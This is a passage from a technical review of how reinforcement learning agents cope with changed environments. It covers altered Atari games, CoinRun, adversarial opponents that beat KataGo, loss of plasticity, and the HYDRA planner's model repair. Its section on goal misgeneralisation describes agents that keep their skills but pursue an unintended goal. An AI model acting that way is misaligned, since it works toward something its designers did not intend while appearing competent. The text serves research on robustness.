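| Freeway: buses, more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero: play starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout: bricks stay hidden until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: the shields move | 699 | 259 | 754 |

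The last column is needed because some altered modes are simply harder. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, new agents coped almost as well with cars that vary their speed as with the default traffic, so the frozen agent must have lost half its score there because of its policy. In the heavier traffic even new agents did badly, but the frozen agent scored below the 5.0 achieved by a policy that ignores the screen and always repeats the single best action.

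Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agents every 500,000 frames during training. In the modes with heavier traffic, scores rose at first, then fell as training in the default mode continued, because the network lost the general things it had learned as it specialised. Two standard remedies for such overfitting are dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large weights. Together they raised the score with variable cars from 15.8 to 20.6 and the score with moving shields from 259 to 456. In most modes, a new agent still did better.

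A year earlier, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) had run a similar test in *Schema Networks* that included an agent with an explicit model. This agent, the Schema Network, learns local rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and plans backwards from a reward. The model-free agent was A3C, which learns a policy from several copies of the game at once. After training on plain Breakout, A3C averaged 0.60 points when the paddle was a few pixels higher, or 11.10 if it also received the positions of objects. The Schema Network averaged 41.42. With a wall in the middle of the screen, A3C averaged 9.55 from images alone, and the Schema Network averaged 35.22.

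The gap is large, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to the change. A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, and Kansky and colleagues give no score for it on the original game, so we can't tell how far its performance dropped, if at all. Their changes also altered the layout but not the dynamics, so the Schema Network's rules stayed correct and it only had to replan. This is good evidence that a correct model carries over to a new layout, but it doesn't test whether an agent can repair a model that the change has made wrong.

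### Easier games and lower scores

If a game becomes harder, a lower score may reflect the added difficulty rather than an agent's failure to adapt. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this ambiguity by making games easier. Their HackAtari software overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game runs, for instance to remove enemies or hold an opponent still. They tested six model-free algorithms on about thirty variations of 17 games, mostly after 200 million frames of training. The table shows three of them: DQN; PPO, which adjusts a policy directly in small steps using fresh experience; and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the game and here had a more elaborate network. Each figure is the mean of the middle half of the scores.

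| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields sit three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
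| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: the flyers keep still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Pong is the clearest example of what goes wrong. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's, and earlier work had found that agents learn to rely on it. In the altered game the ball moves exactly as before, but the paddle's height no longer indicates where the ball is. DQN and PPO, which used to win almost every point, now lose most of them. Blüml and colleagues call this shortcut learning, meaning that the agent picks the right actions for the wrong reasons, and nobody notices until the cue stops matching the ball.

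Raw scores are hard to compare because some changes also alter how many points are available. In Kangaroo, the mother kangaroo scores by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. If most of the original 13,525 points came from monkeys, no agent could match that score in the altered game. But the fruit and the joey were still there, so PPO's score of zero means it reached neither. The altered Star Gunner was evidently easier for two of the three agents, whose scores rose fourfold and fivefold, while PPO lost most of its points.

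To check that people find these games easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 online participants. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, was tested on it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they could learn while playing the variation and the agents' weights stayed fixed. Some of the human advantage may come from fast adaptation rather than from a more general policy at the start.

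The frozen agents lacked a model of the environment, but the form of their input also affected how well they coped with changes. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive descriptions of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, though most changes to the gameplay still did. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, also gave each object's position relative to the player, so that an object five pixels to the player's right gives the network the same input wherever the two are on the screen. On the HackAtari variations, a frozen model-free agent with this input lost 4 per cent of its score, whereas the same network, also frozen but given ordinary screen coordinates, lost 30 per cent.

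Derstroff and colleagues tested their own method, which reads the positions from the game's memory, and they note that their Atari results show robustness only to shifts in position. Still, the difference between 30 and 4 per cent came entirely from the form of the input. Much of what these tests measure as rigidity can apparently be removed without any model of how the game works, as long as the designer knows in advance which aspects of a scene shouldn't matter.

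*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026), the most recent work in this line, rewrites the Atari games so that experimenters can edit the rules directly. HackAtari could mostly only cancel parts of a game, whereas the new code can move the ladders in Kangaroo or turn a bonus into a penalty. PPO agents trained on 15 unmodified games usually scored lower on the modified ones and rarely scored higher. Agents learn the original and rewritten games at similar rates, but the paper warns that a policy trained on the original emulator cannot simply be moved to the new version, because small differences in implementation are enough to stop it from working.

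JAXtari also makes retraining fast. A PPO agent can complete 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on a single GPU. Retraining may therefore be a sensible response to a novelty for a developer who can simulate the changed game. But a deployed agent usually has no simulator of the changed world, because building one would require knowing what had changed.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

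The Pong agents became incompetent when their cue failed. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, an agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an example in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player avoids monsters and pits and earns a reward only for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters then placed it at random, the agent still ran and jumped capably, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

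The success rate alone would hide much of this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent, included to show how often a player picks up the coin merely in passing, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's better survival could explain the difference, and it did run straight past coins.

A little variety in training largely fixes the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level. When the coin is always at the end, the agent gets the same rewards whether the goal is to reach the coin or to reach the end, and an agent that learned a model from the same levels would face the same ambiguity. But a model-free agent can also do poorly when the training data does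 show what causes reward. Kansky and colleagues trained the model-based Schema Network and the model-free A3C on Breakout with rewarding and penalised bricks mixed at random, so colour was the only consistent guide to reward. When they then put all the rewarding bricks on one side, the Schema Network aimed for that side and scored 5.77, while A3C scored 1.55 even with object information.

Goal misgeneralisation is also hard to detect. When the coin in CoinRun is moved, gravity, monsters and jumps all behave as before, so an agent that monitors only its predictions of movement would find nothing wrong. The main sign of a problem is the missing reward at the end of the level, which a frozen policy does not use.

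### Exact rules do not protect a Go program

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, chooses its moves by searching possible continuations using the exact rules of Go. A neural network trained on the program's games against itself proposes moves and evaluates the positions where the search stops. On average such programs play far better than any human, but researchers trained opponents that beat KataGo by playing moves unlike those in its training games.

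*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) examines three ways to defend against this, one of which replaces the program's network with a different type. A defended program withstood the original attack. The opponent then trained further against the defence, using 8 per cent of the computing power it took to build the defence, and won again with a slight variant of its old strategy.

The rules of Go had not changed, and the program's model of them was perfect. The opponent's behaviour was new, and this kind of change belongs under "agents" in the SAIL-ON list. Search can correct the network's errors only as far ahead as it looks, and beyond that point the program depends on values learned from familiar play. The result shows that an agent with a correct transition model can still fail in the way that frozen policies do, if learned estimates determine what the model is used for. It doesn't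 show that explicit models are useless, since an opponent trained to find weaknesses is a much harsher test than a change in the weather.

### When training continues

A frozen agent cannot recover, so these results don't measure how long recovery takes. Farebrother and colleagues provided some evidence on this by starting a new training run from the old weights in each altered mode. In Freeway with variable cars, the score rose from 15.8 to 20.8 after 10 million frames and to 31.4 after 50 million, slightly above a new agent's 29.9. In Breakout with hidden bricks, it fell from 43.4 to 11.5 before climbing to 69.1. In Hero, starting from the old weights lowered the score: the agent reached 497 points, compared with 1,425 for a new agent.

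Ten million frames are about 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second, which counts as retraining by the standards of open-world learning. The experimenters also knew that the game had changed and started the new run themselves. Agents that had trained with dropout and the weight penalty recovered faster. In the Freeway mode with buses, they scored 20.2 after 10 million frames, compared with 2.9 for agents trained without these measures. An agent's earlier training therefore affects how quickly it adapts after a change, even if its frozen policy is little better.

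Hero raises the possibility that a trained network is worse at learning than a fresh one. This is called loss of plasticity, and two of its causes are well understood. One is inactive units. A typical unit in a deep network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If training makes the sum negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. The error signal that would adjust its weights is then also zero, so the unit stays inactive. As such units accumulate, the network has fewer left that can learn.

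The other cause is that weights tend to grow during long training. A correction of a given size changes a large weight by a smaller proportion than a small one, and very large weights can also make training unstable. In ordinary training, a network gets small, varied random weights only once, at the start.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows the effect in agents that repeatedly cycled through ten Atari games in a fixed order, playing each for 20 million steps at a time. Both DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, lost some of their ability to learn as the cycle repeated. In the same paper, agents showed no loss when they moved through ten modes of Freeway or ten modes of Space Invaders. This exception matters because a new mode of a familiar game is much closer to a novelty than a different game is. Loss of plasticity seems to need large or repeated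 changes, so it may explain little of an agent's trouble after a single small change.

### The walking robot and continual backpropagation

In the slippery Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk forward while the friction between its feet and the ground changes every 2 million steps. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a current version in which each new friction value lies between 0.02 and 2.00, with every tenfold range within those limits equally likely. The robot may go from a surface about as slippery as ice to one with a hundred times the friction.

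According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), ordinary PPO got rapidly worse on this task as the friction kept changing. Three modified versions did much better, including one that penalised large weights. Another, shrink and perturb, repeatedly scaled down all the weights slightly and added a little random noise, which can reactivate inactive units.

The third and best used continual backpropagation, which keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is, based on how active it is and how strongly later layers depend on it. At intervals, the method replaces a very small share of the least useful units with new ones. A new unit gets random input weights, but its output weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's output. The method doesn't replace a new unit for a set period, the maturity threshold, so that the unit has time to become useful.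 These replacements keep giving the agent the small random weights that a network has at the start of training. With this method, PPO continued to perform almost as well as it had at first, though it lost some plasticity.

Later work has mostly combined remedies. One common addition is a change to Adam, the standard procedure for updating the weights. Adam divides a running average of recent error signals by a running average of their size. With the usual settings, the first average covers roughly the last ten updates and the second roughly the last thousand. If the error signals suddenly grow after the environment changes, the second average rises too slowly and the updates become much too large. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity* therefore compares standard PPO with a version that computes both averages over the same short window and adds a weight penalty and continual backpropagation.

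*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a more general cause, roughly that few directions remain in which changing the network's weights does anything useful. Its comparison on slippery Ant includes a plain weight penalty, both alone and combined with continual backpropagation. The range of proposed remedies suggests that researchers have not agreed on one cause.

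At best, these methods let an old network learn as quickly as a new one, so they don't solve the main difficulty, which is that even a new network learns slowly. At the usual limit of 1,000 steps per episode, the 2 million steps between changes of friction are at least 2,000 attempts at walking. An agent that recovers within that period has kept its plasticity, but it hasn't adapted within a few attempts.

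### Old experience and too little exploration

Two other features of model-free training can slow recovery even in a network whose plasticity is intact. One is the replay buffer, which often holds a million transitions. Farebrother and colleagues' DQN samples uniformly from its buffer, so an old transition is as likely to be used as a new one. If a million-transition buffer is full when the environment changes, only 1 per cent of the training examples come from the changed environment after 10,000 further steps, and the old environment supplies most of them until 500,000 steps have passed.

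The effect can be larger than these shares suggest, because a change usually affects particular places, such as the broken bridge, and old examples of those places may outnumber new ones by far more than in the buffer as a whole. A smaller buffer would discard the old examples sooner, but training on a narrow range of recent ones tends to be less stable. PPO discards its data after each round of updates, so its decline on slippery Ant can't be due to stale replay.

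The second feature is reduced exploration. A DQN typically begins training with random actions and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimated value, until only a small share, often 1 to 10 per cent, are random. This suits a fixed world, where random actions become less useful as the agent learns. Suppose that after a change, the only way to the goal is a sequence of five moves, and at each step the agent ranks the required move below another of its four possible actions. An agent that acts entirely at random completes the sequence about once in 1,000 tries. An agent that acts at random only 1 per cent of the time completes it about once in ten trillion tries.

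An agent can sometimes adapt without randomness, since the Q-learning agent at the bridge turned back once its values had fallen. Exploration matters most where the agent never learned the new solution or where, as with Sutton's shortcut, the old behaviour still works. PPO's policy is itself random, and training makes it less so as the agent becomes more successful. Blüml and colleagues gave their PPO agents a small bonus for staying random, with a weight of 0.01.

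An agent could remedy both problems by dropping the affected memories and exploring more once the environment has changed, but it would first have to detect the change, and standard DQN and PPO have no way to do this. Adding a detector would give them one of the three abilities that open-world learning requires, though it would not make them fully model-based. The experiments on Atari games and slippery Ant do not show how much of the delay each problem causes.

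### Who chose the changes, and which agents were missing

A designer cannot use these tests to estimate how often a deployed agent will fail. For the comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues selected 15 variations on which most agents' scores fell and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before. This is a reasonable way to show that such cases exist, but it makes the share of failures among the 15 almost meaningless as an estimate for changes in general. Farebrother and colleagues used modes that others had designed long before, which removes most of this bias, but they tested 13 of the 414 combinations of mode and difficulty available in Atari games.

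The experiments also don't show that the failures come from the lack of a model, because almost none of them include a planner with outdated rules for comparison. All the agents in Blüml and colleagues' results, in JAXtari and in the comparisons on slippery Ant are model-free. Blüml and colleagues mention Dreamer, an agent that plans with a learned neural model, but report no results for it. Mohan and colleagues' comparison of HYDRA with a DQN on the cart task is an exception. Among the altered games, only Kansky and colleagues' Breakout includes a model-based agent, and the experimenters left that agent's model correct.

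## How model-based diagnosis and repair works

Before an agent can repair an outdated model, it has to find the part that is wrong. Engineers worked on the same problem in broken machines decades before open-world learning became a field. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes the General Diagnostic Engine, a program that locates faulty parts in a circuit by comparing measured values with a model's predictions. De Kleer later helped design HYDRA, which uses the same kind of comparison to find errors in an agent's model of the world.

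### Finding the faulty part

The main example is a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Multiplier M1 receives 3 and 2, and M2 and M3 each receive 2 and 3, so all three should produce 6. Adder A1 adds the results of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both should produce 12. A technician measures 10 at A1 and 12 at A2.

The prediction for A1 depends on M1, M2 and A1, so at least one of them is faulty. A set of parts that cannot all be working is called a conflict. The correct output at A2 reveals another conflict. If M1 and A1 work, M2 must have produced 4 for A1 to output 10. If M3 also works, it sent 6 to A2, and a working A2 would have added 4 and 6 to get 10. A2 produced 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working.

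A diagnosis must include at least one part from every conflict, a rule that *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) calls the hitting-set property. Four diagnoses do this without including an unnecessary part: A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with A2, and M2 with M3. M2 alone is not enough, because its error would also have appeared at A2 unless a second fault cancelled it.

The engine ranks these diagnoses by probability. If each part fails independently one time in a hundred, either single fault is about a hundred times as likely as either pair. The engine then proposes the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty on average, measured by the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of diagnosis i. Here that is the output of M1. A reading of 4 would show that M1 is faulty, and a reading of 6 would make a fault in A1 the most likely diagnosis.

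Model-based diagnosis requires only a description of how each part behaves when it works, not a list of the ways it can break. Reiter proposes a general theory of such diagnosis in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, where a diagnosis is a set of parts whose abnormal behaviour would explain the discrepancy between what the model predicts and what is observed.

De Kleer and Williams distinguish two uses of the comparison: troubleshooting, where a mismatch means the device is faulty, and theory formation, where it means the model is wrong. An agent in a changed world is doing theory formation, which is harder in one respect. A technician can replace M1 without knowing how it failed, but an agent thatzknows its value for gravity is wrong can't predict how a ball will fall until it also finds the new value.

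### New plans and new models

When a plan fails, an agent can sometimes recover without changing its model. It can replan, which means making a new plan from its present state, or it can use plan repair, which adapts the old plan. Mohan and colleagues point out that both methods assume the model is accurate enough and that noise or a rare event caused the failure. Model repair instead changes the model the agent uses to plan.

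The broken bridge from the theory section shows how replanning and plan repair differ from model repair. After a failed crossing, an agent that only replans is still at B and asks its planner for a new route. Its model still contains the rule that going forward from B leads to the goal, so the new plan is to go forward. Plan repair would add the same step. The agent takes the detour only if that rule changes.

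The terms "plan repair" and "model repair" can overlap. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) covers a definition of plan repair as rewriting the planning domain so that an action produces the unexpected state the agent reached. This resembles model repair, but its purpose is to let the planner continue after that one surprise. If a robot drops a cup, the rewritten domain can account for that drop without implying that the robot will drop every future cup.

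HYDRA both replans and repairs its model. One of its test environments is PogoStick, a crafting task in a version of Minecraft. Cutting down a tree there yields a random number of logs up to a maximum, but HYDRA's model has no randomness and always predicts the maximum. If the agent collects too few logs, it replans. Changing the model after every shortfall would only fit it to noise, so the agent needs a way to decide when a prediction error is large enough to justify a repair.

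### From observation to comparison

HYDRA first infers the state of the environment. In ScienceBirds, a version of Angry Birds, the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs sheltered by blocks. The game supplies the outline and colours of each object, and a statistical classifier assigns the object to one of 13 known types. HYDRA combines these observations with background assumptions about things it can't observe, such as that gravity is 9.8 and that a pig has 10 life points. These assumptions are the part of the state description most likely to become outdated.

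The agent then chooses a task. Each task has a goal, conditions under which it may be useful, and the part of the model needed to plan for it. In ScienceBirds, each task is to hit a particular pig, and the agent starts with the one it can reach with the lowest shot. In PogoStick, it first tries to craft the pogo-stick and then visits traders. If that isn't enough, it explores other rooms, opens safes and chests, and tries to mine unfamiliar objects.

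HYDRA next writes the state and goal as a planning problem in PDDL+ and passes it to a planner named Nyx. The agent chooses its actions, but events and processes in the model take effect automatically whenever their conditions hold. For example, a bird's flight is a process, and its collision with a block is an event. The planner can also choose to let time pass, which applies any active processes.

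The third test environment, CartPole++, is a version of the cart task in which the agent can push the cart in four directions. The model's movement process adds velocity × elapsed time to the cart's position and acceleration × elapsed time to its velocity, and updates the pole's angles in the same way. The planner advances this process in steps of 0.02 seconds and looks for a plan that keeps the pole up for 200 steps. It gives priority to states with a low value of √(θx² + θy²) × (time remaining), where θx and θy are the pole's lean in two directions. This favours an upright pole late in the episode.

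HYDRA carries out the plan action by action and records each observation, action and next observation as the observed trajectory. It can run the same plan through its model to produce a predicted trajectory and compare the two.

### Three monitors

The first of HYDRA's three monitors looks for unknown objects. In PogoStick, the game labels every object, so the monitor only checks each label against a list. In ScienceBirds, it reports a possible novelty when the classifier gives every known type a probability below 0.65. It missed an orange bird that the experimenters added, because the classifier identified it as a red one.

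The plan inconsistency monitor compares the observed trajectory with the predicted one. It can detect a change in how the world works even when every object looks familiar, and it is the monitor most closely tied to model repair.

The reward divergence monitor checks for unexpected scores. For ScienceBirds, Mohan and colleagues trained a neural network g on about 15,000 examples from ordinary levels to predict the reward for taking action a in state s. The divergence is |g(s, a) − r|, where r is the reward received. The monitor distinguished shots in levels without gravity from ordinary shots fairly well (AUC 0.909), but it was barely better than chance at detecting a storm that pushed the birds (AUC 0.528). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen novel example gets a higher divergence than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance.

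A reward monitor could also detect the missing reward when the coin in CoinRun is moved. But the network that predicts rewards doesn't indicate what has changed, so the monitor can detect a change but not characterise it.

Mohan and colleagues tried several ways to combine the monitors and settled on separate rules for each environment.

| Environment | What the inconsistency score measures | Threshold | When HYDRA declares a novelty |
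|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ | Distance between observed and predicted positions of the cart and angles of the pole | 0.009 | The score exceeds the threshold |
| ScienceBirds | For each shot, 50 points per pig whose survival the model predicted wrongly, plus the error in the bird's maximum height | 10 | An unknown object appears, or the inconsistency score or reward divergence stays above its threshold for more than three consecutive episodes |
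| PogoStick | Difference in the number of objects, plus weighted differences in other properties such as location | 2 | An unknown object appears, or the score exceeds the threshold |

HYDRA responds to an unknown object by interacting with it. In ScienceBirds it shoots a bird at the object, and in PogoStick it picks the object up. It responds to the other signals by changing its model or the order of its tasks.

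The waiting period in ScienceBirds reduces false alarms. The model makes some mistakes even in the original game, and one wrongly predicted pig adds 50 points, five times the threshold. Because HYDRA waits for more than three bad episodes, it needs at least four to respond to a change that these two monitors detect.

### The inconsistency score

The general formula for the score is

C(π, D, τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ_i γ^i ‖S(τ)[i] − S(π, D)[i]‖

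Here π is the plan, D is the agent's model and τ is the observed trajectory, with length |τ|. S(τ)[i] is the i-th observed state, and S(π, D)[i] is the i-th state that the model predicts for the plan. The double bars give the straight-line distance between the two states. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later differences count less. It is separate from the discount on future reward in the Bellman equation.

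Small errors grow over the course of a prediction, which is why the score discounts later differences. Suppose the environment has not changed, but the agent's first reading of the cart's velocity is wrong by 0.01 units per second. By the end of a four-second episode, the predicted position is wrong by 0.04 units. Without discounting, the average error is about 0.02, more than twice the CartPole++ threshold. With a γ of 0.9, for instance, the score falls to about 0.00009, far below the threshold.

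A weak but real force on the cart would also cause a slow divergence, so the discount would reduce its effect on the score too. Early differences make up most of the discounted sum, which is then divided by the length of the trajectory. The same early differences therefore give a score ten times as high if the pole falls after 20 steps as they do if it stays up for 200. This makes the score most sensitive to changes that quickly make the agent fail.

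HYDRA's designers changed the formula over time, so a threshold chosen for one version would be meaningless for another. *Model-Based Adaptation to Novelty in Open-World AI* (Stern, Piotrowski and colleagues) uses the largest distance between any pair of corresponding states, which is especially sensitive to late errors. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) uses the discounted sum without dividing by length.

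Designers set the threshold by hand after looking at scores from trials without a novelty. If it is too low, the agent alters a good model to fit noise, and if it is too high, the agent misses real changes. The agent can use a very low threshold in CartPole++ because its model of that domain is accurate. It needs a higher one in ScienceBirds because the designers modelled some of the objects only roughly.

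### The search for a repair

Once HYDRA decides that its model needs repair, it looks for a small set of changes that would make the model predict what the agent has just observed. The designers provide a list of adjustable parameters and a fixed step for each. An operator raises or lowers one parameter by one step, and a repair is a sequence of operators.

The search starts with the empty repair, which leaves the model unchanged, and creates new repairs by adding each available operator in turn. For each new repair, HYDRA alters a copy of the model, simulates the recorded plan again and calculates a new inconsistency score. It puts the repairs in a queue, takes out the most promising one and extends it in the same way. This best-first search ranks repairs by both inconsistency score and number of operators, so a shorter repair ranks ahead of a longer one that fits equally well. The search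 stops when a repair brings the score below the threshold.

HYDRA runs all these tests on the record of a single episode, so it can compare hundreds of possible worlds without taking another action in the real one. That episode may not contain enough information to tell the possibilities apart, so HYDRA checks its predictions again in later episodes and may repair the model several times.

Stern and colleagues suggest using a diagnostic engine like the one from 1987 to focus the search, but their implemented agent searches directly through changes to the model. Conflicts would probably not narrow the search much on the cart task. In the circuit, each output depends on only some of the parts, but gravity, mass, length and force all enter the equations for the cart and pole, so one wrong prediction would implicate nearly all of them.

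### A cart that is ten times heavier

In the main CartPole++ test, the cart's mass rises from 1 to 10. HYDRA changes this mass in steps of 1, so the correct repair is nine increases. HYDRA can adjust 14 numbers in this environment: gravity, the pole's length and mass, the cart's mass, the base force of a push, the limit on the pole's angle, a separate adjustment for each of the four pushes, and two velocity components each for the pole and the cart.

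Each of the 14 numbers can go up or down, so the search can extend a repair in 28 ways. Mohan and colleagues give this number, the branching factor, as 2^n for n parameters, which would be 16,384 here. The formula should probably be 2n, because their pseudocode adds one operator at a time, as does the earlier version by Piotrowski and colleagues.

Even with 28 extensions per repair, the number of possibilities grows quickly. There are about ten trillion sequences of nine operators. Many lead to the same model, because the order doesn't matter and a step up cancels a step down. The number of distinct models within nine steps of the original is

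Σ_k 2^k × C(14, k) × C(9, k) = 50,250,765

where k runs from 0 to 9. C(14, k) counts the ways to choose k parameters to change, 2^k the ways to choose a direction for each, and C(9, k) the ways to divide at most nine steps among them so that each gets at least one.

HYDRA limits this growth with focused repair, which allows only repeated use of the same operator. That leaves 28 × 9 = 252 candidates for nine steps. The restriction relies on the idea that a single cause can produce many symptoms. For example, if something turns a mobile robot slightly, its predicted horizontal and vertical positions will both be wrong, but correcting one number may fix both.

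A good ranking lets either search skip most of its candidates. If each added unit of mass improves the fit more than any alternative, the general search needs nine rounds of 28 simulations, and focused repair needs one round of 28 followed by eight single simulations. In Mohan and colleagues' test on a laptop, the general search took 19 seconds and focused repair took 1.34 seconds on average. One reported repair adds 9 to the cart's mass and changes no other parameter, which leaves an inconsistency of 0.0068, just under the threshold.

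### Repairs that fit for the wrong reason

A heavier cart and a weaker push have similar effects, because the cart's acceleration is roughly the force of the push divided by the combined mass of the cart and pole. The pole's mass is 0.1. After the novelty, the cart's mass is 10 and the agent pushes with a force of 10, so the acceleration is roughly 10/10.1, or 0.99. A model with a cart mass of 9 and a force of 9 also gives 0.99, and a model with 5 for each gives 0.98. Both are nine steps from the original model, as is the correct one, so the preference for short repairs can't distinguish between them.

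Focused repair excludes these mixtures, but it still allows nine reductions in force with no change in mass. The predicted acceleration is then 0.91, about 8 per cent too low. A precise enough comparison can rule out this repair, but a loose threshold might let it through.

Accommodation can succeed even when characterisation is wrong. For example, an agent that only pushes the cart could balance the pole reasonably well with any of these models. The difference between them would matter if one of the flying spheres in the harder version of the task hit the cart, because a heavy cart would move much less than a light one. It would also matter to an engineer who wanted to know whether the cart was carrying a load or had a weak motor.

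Piotrowski and colleagues' examples show this mismatch. They tested two novelties on the ordinary cart task. Both lengthened the pole by 0.1, but one also raised gravity by 2.2 and the other also reduced the cart's mass by 0.1. They present two repairs that HYDRA found, one that lengthens the pole by 0.3 and one that raises gravity by 1.0. Neither repair describes either novelty correctly. The preference for short repairs makes such results more likely, because one exaggerated change can take the place of two smaller ones.

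The 1987 engine deals with this ambiguity by keeping all minimal diagnoses and choosing measurements that separate them. HYDRA's search returns only the best repair it has found, and HYDRA then collects whatever evidence its next plan produces. It does not, for instance, choose a push to help distinguish mass from force. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) returns to keeping several possible repairs.

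### Changing the order of tasks

HYDRA can also adapt without changing its model. One altered ScienceBirds level has two pigs and a wooden platform that supports a tower of blocks. HYDRA normally shoots the lower pig first, but here that makes the platform collapse, and the falling blocks cut off every shot at the upper pig. HYDRA can succeed by shooting the upper pig first, but no adjustment to gravity or launch speed in its model would make the usual order work.

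HYDRA finds the new order by task re-prioritisation. It moves the first task on its list to the end, tries the resulting order and keeps it if it works. Mohan and colleagues call this strategy blind because the agent doesn't work out why the old order failed. Each change only rotates the list, so the method can reach both possible orders with two pigs but only 4 of 24 with four. Mohan and colleagues suggest estimating the value of each order from past successes and failures instead.

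Re-prioritisation is closer to trial and error than to diagnosis, but it needs few attempts because the agent chooses among a few complete tasks rather than relearning individual actions.

### What HYDRA takes for granted

Each of HYDRA's trials introduces a single lasting novelty, always between episodes. This makes repair easier because each recorded trajectory comes from a single environment. If gravity changed halfway through an episode, no single value for it would fit the whole trajectory. If a change were temporary, HYDRA might repair its model just before the old conditions returned.

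HYDRA's assumption of a single cause is a step back from the General Diagnostic Engine, which de Kleer and Williams built to handle several faults at once. HYDRA's designers also exclude cascades, in which one fault causes another. But de Kleer and Williams had an easier setting in other ways. They assumed that parts do not change their behaviour over time and that taking a measurement does not affect the device, whereas HYDRA has to predict continuous motion, and everything it observes follows from its own actions.

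HYDRA's designers call the architecture domain-independent, and its planning language and repair algorithm carry over between environments. But for each new environment, someone has to write the model, choose the adjustable parameters and their step sizes, define the inconsistency score, set the threshold and decide how to combine the monitors. Some of these choices are coarse. For example, the pole's mass starts at 0.1 and changes in steps of 0.1, so a single reduction would bring it to zero.

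These choices also limit what the agent can learn. In ScienceBirds, the adjustable parameters are gravity, the birds' launch velocity and the pigs' life points. In PogoStick, they are the amounts of four resources that the agent's actions yield. HYDRA can learn that a tree now gives ten logs instead of two, but it can't add a new rule. If blocks begin to attract the pole in CartPole++, the model needs a new process that depends on their distance from the pole, and no sequence of the available operators can create one.

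In the pseudocode, the general search stops only when the score falls below the threshold, so it can run indefinitely if no available repair fits well enough. Mohan and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that HYDRA will find a correct repair, or any repair within a given time. With its present operators, HYDRA could respond to a storm in ScienceBirds only by adjusting gravity, launch velocity or life points, even though the missing element is wind. Mohan and colleagues plan to add operators that insert or remove conditions, effects and whole processes, which would let HYDRA represent more novelties but would also enlarge the search. Other researchers are trying to generate repairs with language models, as in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026).

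## Head-to-head experiments: robustness, speed and interpretability

HYDRA, a planning agent, can find a cart's new mass in seconds with its repair search. Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA and an agent that keeps learning by trial and error on the same change. They conclude that HYDRA loses less performance at first, recovers in fewer attempts, and records what it has learned in a form that people can read.

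### A cart ten times heavier

Each trial in the main CartPole++ experiment had 30 episodes, and the cart's mass rose from 1 to 10 after the seventh. Mohan and colleagues ran ten trials with each of four agents:

- The static planner used HYDRA's original model throughout.
- The adaptive planner was the full HYDRA agent, with focused repair.
- The static DQN kept the policy it had learned with the light cart.
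- The adaptive DQN started with the same policy and kept updating its weights.

All four agents balanced the pole perfectly or almost perfectly before the change. The two static agents served as controls, since a change that didn't hurt them would have been too mild to test adaptation. HYDRA later returned to full reward, which shows that balancing the pole on the heavy cart was still possible and that the losses came from the agents.

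The adaptive DQN had far more to relearn than the adaptive HYDRA agent. Further training could alter any of the roughly half a million weights in the DQN's network, while HYDRA had 14 adjustable numbers, only one of which was wrong.

### The first drop

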